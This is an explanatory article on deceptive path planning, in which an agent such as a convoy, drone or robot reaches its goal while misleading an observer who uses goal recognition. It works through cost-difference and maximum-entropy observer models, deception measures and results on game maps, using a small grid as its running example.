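# Model-based deceptive planning with intention recognition

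## Planning a task while someone watches

Deceptive planning is a branch of automated planning in which an agent, such as a vehicle, a robot or a piece of software, has a task to finish while an observer tries to infer its goal from its behaviour. The planner looks for behaviour that reaches the goal and keeps the observer mistaken or undecided on the way. One method uses intention recognition (or goal recognition), which infers a probability for each candidate goal from observed behaviour. The planner runs that inference on moves it has not yet made, predicts what the observer would believe after each of them, and chooses accordingly.

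Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), give the example of a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five possible destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin once the destination is clear. The shortest route takes the least time but reveals the most, because a driver who wants to save time usually stops making progress towards the other four destinations well before arriving. They measured this effect on 50 route-finding problems built from video-game maps. Each problem had one true goal, which the agent pursues, and three decoys that the observer also considers possible. They tested each route only up to the distance from the true goal at which concealment becomes impossible. A recognition program ranked the true goal first, with no ties, on 60 per cent of the shortest routes halfway along that stretch and on 88 per cent near its end.

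Hiding the true goal made routes longer. The shortest routes averaged 215.9 in length, while routes that went to a decoy first and then to the true goal averaged 375.2. A more careful search found routes on which the true goal was never the single most likely one before the limit. These averaged 248.7, about 15 per cent longer than the shortest routes.

An agent can take a longer, deceptive route only if it has time to spare. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give the example of a delivery drone that protects itself by misleading hostile observers about its destination. In their largest test, they planned trips across Manhattan using real traffic speeds and required the agent to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. The planner returned a shortest route with no deception under a 30-minute limit, while under a 40-minute limit the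 agent headed for the decoy before turning to its true goal.

The observer in these problems watches but does not plan. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, use the example of robbers who head for one of three banks while the police try to work out which one, so they can set a trap there. The police may see every move and be unsure only of the robbers' intention. They do not move around the map, and their beliefs change by a fixed rule as they watch. The agent is therefore the only decision-maker, and the planner can treat the observer's belief as one more thing that the agent's actions affect. If the police could also plan, the problem would become a two-player game. Savas and colleagues point out that game-theoretic methods are generally limited to small problems because equilibria are hard to compute.

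### A grid with one true goal and one decoy

A small example shows the trade-off. An agent starts at cell (0,0) of an open grid. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and each move counts as one step. Its true goal T is at (4,6), four columns to the right and six rows up, and a decoy D is at (−4,6). Each goal is 10 steps from the start, and the two are 8 steps apart. The observer knows that the agent is heading for one of them but not which one.

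There are 210 shortest routes to T, each made of four moves right and six moves up. They differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the agent's goal. An agent that starts by moving right has already left every shortest route to D. An agent that moves up six times and then turns right also reaches T in 10 moves, but its first six moves fit a trip to D equally well. At (0,6), where it has to turn, it is 4 steps from either goal.

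The agent can also move towards the decoy first, going some columns left, then up, then right to T. Each column adds two steps, one out and one back. A route that goes two columns left takes 14 steps. One that goes four columns left reaches D and takes 18, nearly twice as long as the honest route. How long each route would keep an observer mistaken depends on how the observer reasons, not only on the geometry.

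### The vocabulary of decision processes

Most work on this subject describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four main parts. A state describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next; on the grid, it is the agent's cell. Actions are what the agent can do in a state. Transition probabilities give the probability of each possible next state for each state and action, and together they are called the dynamics of the environment. On the grid they are all 0 or 1, since a move to the right, for example, always succeeds. A drone in gusty wind might instead reach the intended cell with probability 0.9 and a neighbouring cell with probability 0.1. The fourth part is a reward or cost for each step. Work on routes usually minimises costs, while work on learning usually maximises rewards, and a cost of 1 is the same as a reward of −1.

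A solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A fixed route would not be enough in general, because an agent whose moves can misfire does not know in advance which cells it will pass through. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Many formulations shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the value becomes

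V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the expected value and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards of the successive steps from state s. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its face value. With γ = 1 there is no discounting.

Each goal has its own Q-function, where Q(s,a) is the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-function for its goal can simply pick the action with the highest value. At the start of the grid, without discounting, the Q-function for T gives −10 for right and up and −12 for left and down, because a wrong first step adds two moves, one out and one back. The Q-function for D gives −10 for left and up and −12 for right and down. Up is the only first move that is best for both goals, and a planner can work this out from the Q-values without a map.

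*Planning and Plan Recognition* (Geffner, 2011) describes planning as the model-based approach to choosing actions, in which behaviour follows from a model of the actions and goals, and contrasts it with learning control from experience. A model-based method computes behaviour from dynamics that someone has supplied or the agent has estimated, while a model-free method learns by trial which actions lead to good outcomes, without representing the dynamics. "Model" here means a model of the environment. A deceptive planner also needs a separate model of how the observer draws conclusions, and a method with no model of the environment can still depend heavily on its model of the observer.

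### Hiding the true and showing the false

The usual terms for deception come from outside computer science. The military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley defined deception, without moral judgement, as the distortion of perceived reality. They held that there are only two ways to deceive: dissimulation (hiding the true) and simulation (showing the false). *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarises their theory.

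Whaley based his version mainly on cases from war and conjuring, and also drew on diplomats, con artists, poker players and football quarterbacks, according to the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991). He divided each half into three forms. Masking, repackaging and dazzling hide something real, while mimicking, inventing and decoying display something false. He sorted an exhaustive list of magic tricks into the nine possible pairings, but the Council noted that it was not yet known whether other judges would sort them the same way.

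Planning research kept the two halves, dissimulation and simulation, but made little use of the six forms. Masters and Sardina remark that the only reality in path-planning is movement towards a goal, so there is not much to falsify on a map. Dissimulation means moving so that the observer cannot tell the goals apart, and simulation means moving so that a decoy looks more probable than the true goal. Savas and colleagues call their versions ambiguity and exaggeration. On the grid, going straight up is dissimulation and heading left towards D is simulation. Whaley thought that every deception contains both parts. Under Masters and Sardina's slightly different definitions, deception always involves dissimulation but not necessarily simulation. The grid fits their version, since an agent can hide T by going straight up without pointing to D in particular.

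Successful simulation sends the assassin to the wrong address, while successful dissimulation leaves the assassin's controller not knowing where to send anyone. The controller may still guess correctly, and with two possible goals a blind guess is right half the time. Masters and Sardina mention an earlier robotic experiment with each form. For simulation, Shim and Arkin's robot squirrels visited empty food caches whenever they detected a possible thief, and they kept their food significantly longer than robots that did not. For dissimulation, Root and colleagues planned reconnaissance flights over every road that could carry military traffic, so that the flights would not reveal which road mattered.

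### Goal recognition turned round

To mislead an observer systematically, a planner needs a procedure that infers goals from actions as the observer would. Recognition programs had traditionally compared behaviour with a library of ready-made plans. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a description of the possible actions and a list of possible goals. They described plan recognition as planning in reverse, because a recogniser starts from actions and looks for the goal that explains them. Slightly modified planning algorithms could therefore be used for recognition. This version kept a goal on the list only if some optimal plan for it matched the observations, which is too strict when an agent does not act optimally. If the agent on the grid steps left and then right, no shortest route to T contains the first move and no shortest route to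 D contains the second, so both goals are ruled out. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) replaced this test with a probability for each goal, derived from differences in cost.

Masters and Sardina took a program that ranks goals by how likely they look and used it to search for routes along which the true goal ranks low. Their maps were deterministic, meaning that every move had a certain outcome. A year later, Ornik and Topcu gave a general account that also covers MDPs, with rewards that depend on what the observer believes. In 2021 Liu and colleagues treated each candidate goal as a candidate reward function and chose actions by comparing the corresponding Q-functions. In 2022 Savas and colleagues introduced a method that predicts the observer's beliefs in an uncertain environment, then computes an optimal deceptive policy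 by linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Both methods depended on known dynamics in practice, although Liu and colleagues had designed theirs with model-free problems in mind. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, showed that one of Liu and colleagues' methods performed badly when the agent had to learn its Q-functions by trial and error, and they built a model-free method that avoided this problem. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, studied an observer who meets the agent many times and learns from each encounter.

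On the grid, a planner still has no basis for choosing between the straight climb and a detour to the left. It needs a rule that turns the agent's position or past moves into a probability for T and a probability for D, so that it can predict what the observer will believe when the agent is at a given cell. It also needs a value for a wrong or undecided belief, because each column to the left adds two steps and the map alone doesn't show whether the detour is worth the extra steps. Finally, before the agent sets out, the planner must know where each action leads, which goals the observer has in mind, and a good deal more about the observer. Ornik and Topcu list three things it may lack: what the observer currently believes, how that belief changes with new evidence, and how the belief affects the reward the agent actually receives.

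## How intention recognition models what the observer believes

The usual way to turn behaviour into a probability for each goal is inverse planning. The observer assumes that the agent is roughly efficient, asks how well each candidate goal would explain what the agent has done, and combines the answers with Bayes' rule:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′).

O is the observed behaviour. P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to goal G before seeing anything. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with goal G would behave this way. The sum runs over all candidate goals and makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

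Suppose the observer of the grid expects an agent bound for T to start by moving up or right with a probability of 0.44 each, and left or down with a probability of 0.06 each. For an agent bound for D, the probabilities of left and right are swapped. If both goals have equal priors and the agent moves right, the observer's probability for T rises to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.06) = 0.88. If the agent moves up instead, the probability stays at 0.5, because that move is equally likely under both goals.

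The hard part is finding the likelihoods. The observer has to decide how much less likely a costly move is than a cheap one.

### Comparing costs

Ramírez and Geffner calculate two costs for each goal. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)),

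where β is a positive number that sets how strictly the observer expects the agent to be efficient. When the observed actions add nothing to the cost, Δ is zero and the likelihood is one half. The more they add, the smaller the likelihood.

On the grid, an agent has moved right to (1,0). Reaching T takes 10 steps whether the agent goes through (1,0) or starts upwards, so Δ is 0 for T. Reaching D takes 12 steps through (1,0) instead of 10, so Δ is 2 for D. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.50 for T and 0.12 for D, and the probability of T is 0.81.

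Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals. Its route is not a shortest route to any of them, so their earlier all-or-nothing test would have ruled out all six. The new method favoured three goals for the first three steps, two after step 7, and only the true goal after step 11. They also tested it on six kinds of planning problem, including block stacking, parcel delivery and computer intrusion. With exact costs, the true goal was always among the most probable when the program was given at least half of the agent's actions. With only a tenth, this held in 75 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the kind.

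Many plans may lead to the same goal. A full calculation would add up their probabilities, but Ramírez and Geffner approximate the sum using a single optimal plan. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one includes the observed actions, the likelihood should be about a quarter, but their formula gives a half.

It is also slow, because a planning program must solve two problems for every goal. The block-stacking problems had 20 possible goals and took 20 to 35 minutes each on average when the planner computed exact costs.

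### Why the start and the current position are enough

Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, reduced this to a much simpler calculation for route-finding. They first replaced the lowest-cost route that avoids the observed places with the lowest-cost route overall. The two costs are equal unless every lowest-cost route to the goal passes through the observed places, which never happened in their randomly generated tests.

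They then removed the history. The cheapest route to a goal through the observed places has two parts: the part up to the agent's current position, and the part from there to the goal. The first part costs the same whichever goal the agent has, so it drops out when the observer compares goals. What remains is the cost difference,

cost difference = c(now, G) − c(start, G),

where c is the cheapest cost between two places. The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most probable. At (1,0) on the grid, the cost difference is 9 − 10 = −1 for T and 11 − 10 = 1 for D.

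The proof covers only the ranking of the goals, not their exact probabilities. If these two values replace Δ in Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the probability of T is 0.73 instead of 0.81. With a plain exponential likelihood instead, exp(−cost difference), the probability is 0.88. Masters and Sardina found such discrepancies in their tests and reduced them by adding a large constant to every cost difference, which makes the original formula behave almost like the plain exponential. With or without the constant, the short formula always ranked the same goal first, or tied for first, as the original did.

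The two formulas sometimes rank goals differently. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, give the example of a passenger who boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road in London and is next seen at Great Portland Street. The passenger may be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street, all further along the line. Under the short formula, the three are equally probable. The original formula favours King's Cross, the nearest of the three, because avoiding Great Portland Street would mean going round the other way, which would add the most to that trip. Masters and Sardina doubt that this is a sound reason to prefer King's Cross.

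Because the ranking depends only on the start and the current position, anyone who knows the entrances and the possible destinations can calculate it for every place on the map before the agent arrives. Masters and Sardina suggest that airport security could use these rankings to watch only the places where a particular boarding gate is the most probable destination. A deceptive planner can use the same rankings to find the places where its true goal looks improbable.

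The shortcut works because a position on a map contains everything that matters about the agent's situation. This often isn't true of other tasks. Masters and Sardina imagine someone who may be planning either to shoot an ambassador or to go on holiday. An observer sees the person load a gun and later arrive at the airport. The person's location doesn't show whether they are carrying a gun or a suitcase, so using only the last observation would discard the most important evidence. The shortcut also requires that the start is known and that the agent passed through the observed places in the order it was seen there.

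### The maximum-entropy observer

Savas and colleagues designed their observer for environments in which moves can have unintended results. It follows the principle of maximum entropy, so it expects the most random behaviour that fits its assumptions about the agent. This randomness is measured by entropy, which for a policy π in state s is H = −Σ π(s,a) log π(s,a). Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log 4, or about 1.39, if it chooses among four moves with equal probability.

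To set up this observer, the planner needs a prior for each goal, a cost c(s,a) for each action in each state, and an efficiency parameter α. The priors are usually equal if the observer meets the agent only once, and may come from past behaviour if they meet repeatedly. The cost represents what the observer thinks the agent is trying to minimize. For movement this is normally distance, a choice Savas and colleagues support by citing research on how 12-month-old infants interpret the behaviour of others. The efficiency parameter sets how far from optimal the observer expects the agent to act, with larger values meaning less efficient behaviour.

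For each goal G, the observer expects the agent to follow the policy that minimises

E[ Σ γₒᵗ⁻¹ ( c(sₜ,aₜ) − α H(π(sₜ,·)) ) ]

among the policies that reach G with the highest achievable probability. The observer's discount factor, γₒ, is just below 1. The formula subtracts α times the entropy from the cost of each step, so α sets how much extra cost the observer will accept in exchange for randomness. As α approaches zero, the observer expects only the cheapest routes. If α is very large, the observer expects the agent to wander.

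The planner finds this policy by soft value iteration. It sets the value of the goal, V_G(G), to 0 and the value of every other state to a very large negative number. Then it repeats two calculations until the values stop changing:

Q_G(s,a) = −c(s,a) + γₒ Σ P(s,a,s′) V_G(s′)

V_G(s) = α log Σ exp( Q_G(s,a) / α ).

The first subtracts the cost of an action from the discounted expected value of the state it leads to, with P(s,a,s′) as the transition probabilities. The second takes a soft maximum over the actions. The result is close to the largest Q-value but slightly higher when several actions are nearly as good. Finally, the expected probability of each action is

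π_G(s,a) = exp( (Q_G(s,a) − V_G(s)) / α ).

At the start of the grid, the ordinary Q-values for T are −10 for up and right and −12 for left and down. With α = 1, the soft maximum is −9.18, and the probabilities are 0.44 for each good move and 0.06 for each bad one, as in the opening example.

The likelihood of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its moves. When moves never misfire and there is no discounting, each factor is exp((−cost of the step + value of the next state − value of this state) / α). In the product, every value in the middle of the route appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. If C is the total cost so far, this leaves

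P(O | G) = exp( (V_G(now) − V_G(start) − C) / α ).

C is the same for every goal, so Bayes' rule removes it, and the observer's belief is

P(G | start, now) = P(G) exp( (V_G(now) − V_G(start)) / α ) / Σ P(G′) exp( (V_G′(now) − V_G′(start)) / α ).

Savas and colleagues omit the factor 1/α from this formula, although they include it in the formula for the policy. The omission is correct if the costs have already been divided by α, which they mention as an option. Otherwise the factor is needed unless α = 1. With α = 5, for example, an observer who uses shortest distances as values would assign T a probability of 0.60 after one step to the right, while the formula without the factor would give 0.88.

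The planner runs soft value iteration once for each goal and stores the results, so it has the observer's belief at every state before the agent moves. Savas and colleagues then feed these beliefs into a linear program that chooses the policy.

The formula is an approximation when moves can misfire, and Savas and colleagues limit it to cases where randomness has little effect on the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent on the grid tries to move up and a gust of wind carries it right. The attempted move fits both goals equally well, so seeing the attempt should tell an observer nothing about the goal. But the formula uses only where the agent ended up, so it raises the probability of T.

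Soft values depend on the number of routes to a goal as well as their length. There are 210 shortest routes from the start to each goal, but from (1,0) there are 84 to T and 462 to D. When α is small compared with the step cost, this difference lowers the log-odds of T over D at (1,0) by about 1.7. With α = 0.25, the log-odds are about 6.3 instead of the 8 that distances alone would give, so the observer is still almost certain of T.

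A larger α can make the total weight of all routes infinite. On a large open grid, each additional step multiplies the number of possible routes by about four. If a step costs 1 and α is also 1, that step divides the weight of each route by only 2.72, so the long routes together outweigh the short ones. Savas and colleagues include the discount factor γₒ solely to keep the solution finite. A worked example on the grid is simpler with shortest distances, which the cost-difference rule uses.

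### From Q-differences to the same rule

Liu and colleagues infer the goal from the candidates' Q-functions. They compare each action that the agent took with the best action it could have taken for that goal, and add up the shortfalls:

Δ_G(O) = Σ [ Q_G(s,a) − max Q_G(s,a′) ].

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in state s. An action that is best for G adds zero, and any other action adds a negative number. On the open grid, each step away from a goal adds −2. The probability of G is proportional to P(G) exp(Δ_G(O)). The scale of the rewards determines how strongly a wasted step counts against a goal, because there is no separate efficiency parameter.

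This looks like a record of everything the agent has done. But under three conditions it reduces to the cost-difference rule. The moves must be deterministic, there must be no discounting, and the costs of the steps must be the same for every goal. Let cₜ be the cost of step t, and write V_G for the ordinary value of a state, the one obtained by acting optimally from there. Then:

- The Q-value of the action taken is Q_G(sₜ,aₜ) = −cₜ + V_G(sₜ₊₁), because the agent pays for the step and arrives in a known state.
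- The best Q-value in a state is the value of that state, V_G(sₜ).
- The shortfall for one step is therefore −cₜ + V_G(sₜ₊₁) − V_G(sₜ).

When these shortfalls are added up, the values in the middle cancel as they did for the maximum-entropy observer:

Δ_G(O) = −C + V_G(now) − V_G(start).

The cost so far, C, is again the same for every goal, so it drops out. The value of a state is minus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from it, plus any fixed reward for arriving. That reward cancels when we subtract, so V_G(now) − V_G(start) is minus the cost difference, and the probability of G is proportional to P(G) exp(−cost difference). If ordinary values replace the soft ones, the maximum-entropy observer follows the same rule with the exponent divided by α.

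The three conditions are easy to break. Suppose the agent on the grid steps left and then right, back to where it started. Without discounting, both goals lose 2 and the probability of T returns to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, and no reward for arriving, a step in the wrong direction counts for more when the agent is closer to the goal. The step left moved the agent away from T when it was 10 steps from T, and the step right moved it away from D when it was 9 steps from D. D therefore loses slightly more, and the probability of T ends at 0.515, so the earlier steps still have a small effect.

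The cancellation also fails when moves have uncertain outcomes, because an action's Q-value averages over all possible outcomes while the agent arrives in only one state. In the gust-of-wind example, the Q-difference observer evaluates the attempted upward move and correctly stays undecided. If the candidate goals have different step costs, C differs between them and the history matters again.

### What the observer believes on the grid

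Take an agent in column x and row y, with x between −4 and 4 and y no higher than 6. It is (4 − x) + (6 − y) steps from T and (4 + x) + (6 − y) steps from D. Both goals were 10 steps away at the start, so the cost differences are −x − y for T and x − y for D. The row affects both equally and cancels. With equal priors, the logarithm of the odds of T over D is 2x/α, so

P(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/α)).

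The table gives this probability for three values of α, with a cost of 1 per step. The row for α = 1 also describes the Q-difference observer.

| Column x | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| α = 5 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| α = 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

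With α = 1, an agent that climbs straight up column 0 keeps the observer exactly undecided for six moves. Its first step to the right then raises the probability of T to 0.88. If the agent instead moves one column to the left of the start, the probability falls to 0.12. Continuing to column −4 adds six steps to the trip and lowers the probability by only another 0.12.

Unequal priors move the balance point. If the observer initially thought D was four times as likely as T, the probability of T would be 0.2 throughout column 0, and 0.65 in column 1 with α = 1. The agent would appear to be heading to D even without a detour.

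The bottom row shows why a very large α makes deception pointless. An observer who expects the agent to wander regardless of its goal learns almost nothing from any move. Even the full detour to column −4, which adds eight steps, lowers the probability of T only from 0.50 to 0.40. As α grows without limit, the observer's belief approaches the priors, whatever the agent does. Savas and colleagues describe the limit as all goals being equally likely, which is true if the priors are equal. The agent can't mislead such an observer and doesn't need to hide its goal, so it may as well take the shortest route. In their test on a small map with a cost of 10 per step, the planner took the shortest route once α reached 20.

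The observer's belief depends on the cost of a step relative to α. Doubling both leaves the belief unchanged, so a value of α means little unless the step cost is given with it.

### Detours leave no trace

Under the cost-difference rule, the observer's belief depends on where the agent is and not on how it got there. For example, one agent might reach (0,6) by climbing straight up in 6 moves, while another goes three columns left, six rows up and three columns right in 12. The second agent has wasted 6 steps, so its path fits neither goal well. With α = 1, the likelihood of the first agent's path is 1 for both T and D, and that of the second agent's path is exp(−6), or about 0.0025, for both. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two goals' likelihoods, so the observer assigns each goal a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

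Masters and Sardina acknowledge this limitation in their paper on navigation. Their formula cannot distinguish a traveller who walks straight towards a gate from one who has zigzagged between several other gates, though the direct walker might seem more likely to be going there. Ramírez and Geffner's original formula cannot distinguish them either.

The results are strangest when an agent visits a decoy and leaves. Suppose the agent goes four columns left and six rows up to D, then walks right along the top row to T. The probability of T is 0.0003 at D and rises to 0.002, 0.02 and 0.12 over the next three steps. During those steps, the observer still believes the agent is probably going to D, even though it has just left. The two goals become equally probable only when the agent reaches column 0.

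Masters and Sardina point out that a human who sees the agent reach a decoy without stopping knows at once that it was not the destination, while an automated observer of this kind remains deceived for longer. The formula measures how easily the agent could still get to D, which is very easy from the next cell, and ignores the fact that an agent whose goal was D would have stayed there. Dropping any goal that the agent has reached and left would correct this, but an agent could avoid the correction by turning round one cell before reaching it.

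Savas and colleagues rule out this route differently. In their model every candidate goal is absorbing, so an agent that enters one can never leave. The planner can send the agent up to the edge of a decoy but not through it. The belief is still independent of the path everywhere else.

Because this observer's belief depends only on the agent's current cell, the planner can attach a fixed belief to each cell and does not need to track the agent's past. This also limits what the planner can achieve. A detour misleads the observer only while the agent is on the decoy's side of the grid, and once the agent is back in column 0, the detour no longer affects the observer's belief. An early feint might leave a lasting impression on a person, but a planner that uses this model would find no benefit in it.

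### What the planner assumes about the observer

All these calculations assume that the planner knows which goals the observer is considering. The probabilities of those goals add up to 1, even if none of them explains the behaviour well. Suppose the observer of the grid is also considering a third destination at (0,10) and gives all three equal priors. An agent climbing column 0 then fits all three equally well, so the probability of T is one third rather than the 0.5 the planner expects.

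The planner also has to know which cost function the observer thinks the agent is minimizing. Savas and colleagues assume that it does, which they call a standard assumption, and they assume the same about α. They note that the agent could learn the cost function from demonstrations if the observer cooperated, but an observer the agent wants to deceive is unlikely to cooperate. The planner can easily get the cost function wrong. For example, a driver may take a ring road because it is faster, while an observer who judges routes by distance sees the car moving away from its destination.

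The observer's beliefs also depend on what it can see. Ramírez and Geffner allow gaps in the observations, and the short formula of Masters and Sardina needs only the latest observation. However, that observation must give the agent's exact position, and the observer must know where the agent started. An observer who loses sight of the agent for a while may still hold an old belief when the planner expects a new one.

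Finally, the observer is naive: it does not consider that the agent may be trying to deceive it. Masters and Sardina defend this assumption for a first or only meeting, but expect that an observer who sees the agent repeatedly would adapt. The 12-move route to (0,6) fits neither goal well, which is already a reason for suspicion, but the naive observer ignores it. The recogniser in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) does use such evidence, and becomes less confident when an agent behaves inefficiently.

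## What makes a path deceptive and how it is measured

A planner that can predict the observer's belief at every cell still needs a way to compare routes. The comparison depends on whether the observer is wrong at a given moment, how wrong it is, and for how much of the trip it stays wrong. Masters and Sardina defined all three, and later work has either used or disputed their definitions.

### A single step

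A step is truthful if it leaves the true goal more probable than every other goal. Any other step is deceptive, including one that leaves a tie. On the grid, with equal priors, every step in column 0 or to its left is deceptive, and every step to its right is truthful. This holds for any α, because α affects how strongly the observer favours a goal but not which goal it favours.

Masters and Sardina give a formula for each kind of deception. Simulation is the lead of the best decoy over the true goal:

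simulation = max P(decoy) − P(true goal).

Dissimulation is the observer's uncertainty, which they measure with Shannon entropy:

dissimulation = −Σ P(G) log₂ P(G).

The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, the value would be lowest when the observer is most uncertain, the opposite of what they intend. The value is measured in bits. Two equally probable goals give 1 bit, and five give 2.32 bits.

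On the grid with α = 1, the values are:

| Column | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of T | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Simulation | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 | −0.96 |
| Dissimulation (bits) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Entropy has the same value one column to the left, where the observer is probably wrong, and one column to the right, where the observer is probably right. The problem is worse with three goals, because entropy is 1 bit both when the observer has ruled out the true goal and is split evenly between two decoys, and when the observer is split evenly between the true goal and one decoy. A planner that maximises entropy alone may therefore choose steps that reveal a lot about the true goal. Simulation does not have this weakness, and *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) uses the difference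 that simulation measures as a quantity for a planner to minimise.

### A whole path

An observer who sees everything always learns the true goal eventually, because the agent arrives there and stays. With equal priors, every path therefore starts deceptive and ends truthful. The last deceptive point is the last point on the path where the true goal is not the single most probable goal. Masters and Sardina call a path strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some earlier steps are truthful. On the grid, an agent that steps right, steps back and then climbs column 0 follows a weakly deceptive path, because the observer favours T for one step.

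Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps, so a path with fewer truthful steps has a higher density. The number of deceptive steps does not affect density.

To say how late the last deceptive point comes, one could count the steps before it. Masters and Sardina show why this is misleading. Suppose one path stops being deceptive after 312 steps, with 200 still to go, and another stops after 203, with 10 to go. The first deceives for longer, but its agent then has to cover 200 steps with its goal exposed. The second deceives further, in the sense that its agent gets much closer to the goal first. They therefore measure progress by path completion:

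path completion = c(start, true goal) − c(now, true goal),

where c is again the cheapest cost between two places. Wasted steps add nothing to it. An agent that has taken 10 steps to reach D on the grid is still 8 steps from T, so its path completion is only 2.

Four routes on the grid show how the measures differ:

| Route to T | Total steps | Steps up to the last deceptive point | Density | Path completion there |
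|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 10 | 0 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Up, then right | 10 | 6 | 1/4 | 6 |
| Left to column −4, up to D, then right | 18 | 14 | 1/4 | 6 |
| Ten times left and back, then right and up | 30 | 20 | 1/10 | 0 |

The agent that shuffles left and back deceives for the longest time but gets no closer to its goal by doing so. The detour through D keeps up the deception for longer than the straight climb, but the agent is no closer to the goal when the deception ends. Which measure matters depends on the danger. If the observer needs a fixed time to set a trap once it knows the goal, the agent should care about how far it still has to go at that point. Cao and colleagues report this distance as the number of steps after the last deceptive point. They also report the probability the observer assigns to the true goal and the length of the path relative to the shortest one.

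### Why deception must end before the goal

No route on the grid can reach a path completion above 6. The reason is general, and it follows from the cost-difference rule.

Let a be the lowest cost from the start to the true goal, b the lowest cost from the start to the decoy, and c the lowest cost between the two goals. Assume that every trip costs the same in both directions. Now take any place from which the true goal costs d. The decoy must cost at least c − d from there, because otherwise a trip from one goal to the other through this place would cost less than c, the minimum. The two cost differences are therefore:

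- for the true goal, d − a
- for the decoy, at least (c − d) − b.

The goal with the lower cost difference is more probable. The true goal is certain to be ahead if d − a < c − d − b, which rearranges to

d < (c + a − b) / 2.

Every step closer to the true goal than this distance is truthful, whatever route the agent took. Masters and Sardina call this limit the radius of maximum probability. If there are several decoys, the smallest of their values applies. They derive the expression by finding the point on the lowest-cost route between the two goals where both cost differences are equal. A grid or road network may have no location exactly at that point, in which case the agent's steps become truthful slightly further from the true goal. Masters and Sardina later extended the result to continuous maps.

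On the grid, a and b are 10 and c is 8, so the radius is 4. The agent can keep the observer undecided for at most 6 of the 10 steps (60 per cent). It can do this without extra steps by climbing to (0,6) and then turning right. The cell (4,2) is also 4 steps from T but is not deceptive, because an observer who sees the agent there is almost certain of its goal.

How well a decoy hides the agent's real goal depends on its position. If D were at (2,3), halfway along a shortest route to T, the radius would be 5 and the agent would reveal its goal on leaving D. If D were at (4,10), directly beyond T, then b would be 14, c would be 4 and the radius would be zero. The observer could not tell the goals apart until the agent stopped at T. An agent that can choose its decoy should therefore pick one beyond T on the same route.

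The formula needs only three distances and no probabilities. With equal priors it doesn't depend on α either. Masters and Sardina assume equal priors, but the same argument works without them if the observer follows the maximum-entropy rule with shortest distances as values. The limit then becomes

(c + a − b) / 2 + (α / 2) ln( P(true goal) / P(decoy) ),

where the probabilities are the priors. If the observer of the grid initially thinks D four times as likely as T, the limit falls from 4 to 3.3 with α = 1, which makes no difference on a grid of whole steps. With α = 5 it falls to about 0.5, so the observer can still favour D when the agent is one step from T. An observer with a strong prior and a tolerant view of inefficiency is easy to mislead almost to the end.

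### What deception costs on game maps

Masters and Sardina tested four ways of planning a deceptive route. All four use the decoy that gives the smallest radius, and three aim for the tipping point between this decoy and the true goal.

- Through the decoy: the agent takes a shortest route to the decoy and then goes to the true goal.
- Through the tipping point: the agent takes a shortest route to the tipping point and then goes to the true goal.
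- Leaning towards the decoy: the agent also goes through the tipping point, but the planner makes places that are closer to the true goal than to the decoy look more expensive during the search.
- Pruned search: the planner discards every truthful place on the way to the tipping point and finds the cheapest route through what is left.

People also use the first of these. Masters and Sardina cite a pencil-and-paper study in which Jian and colleagues asked people to draw a route as if someone were watching them. Heading straight for a decoy was one of 38 recognisable strategies.

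On the 50 game-map problems, Masters and Sardina cut off every route at the radius and ran Ramírez and Geffner's recognition method at six checkpoints along what remained. The table gives the percentage of routes that were deceptive at each checkpoint, and planning times as multiples of the time needed to plan a shortest route.

| Route | Average cost | Planning time | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
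|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 1 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Through the decoy | 375.2 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Through the tipping point | 245.2 | 10 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
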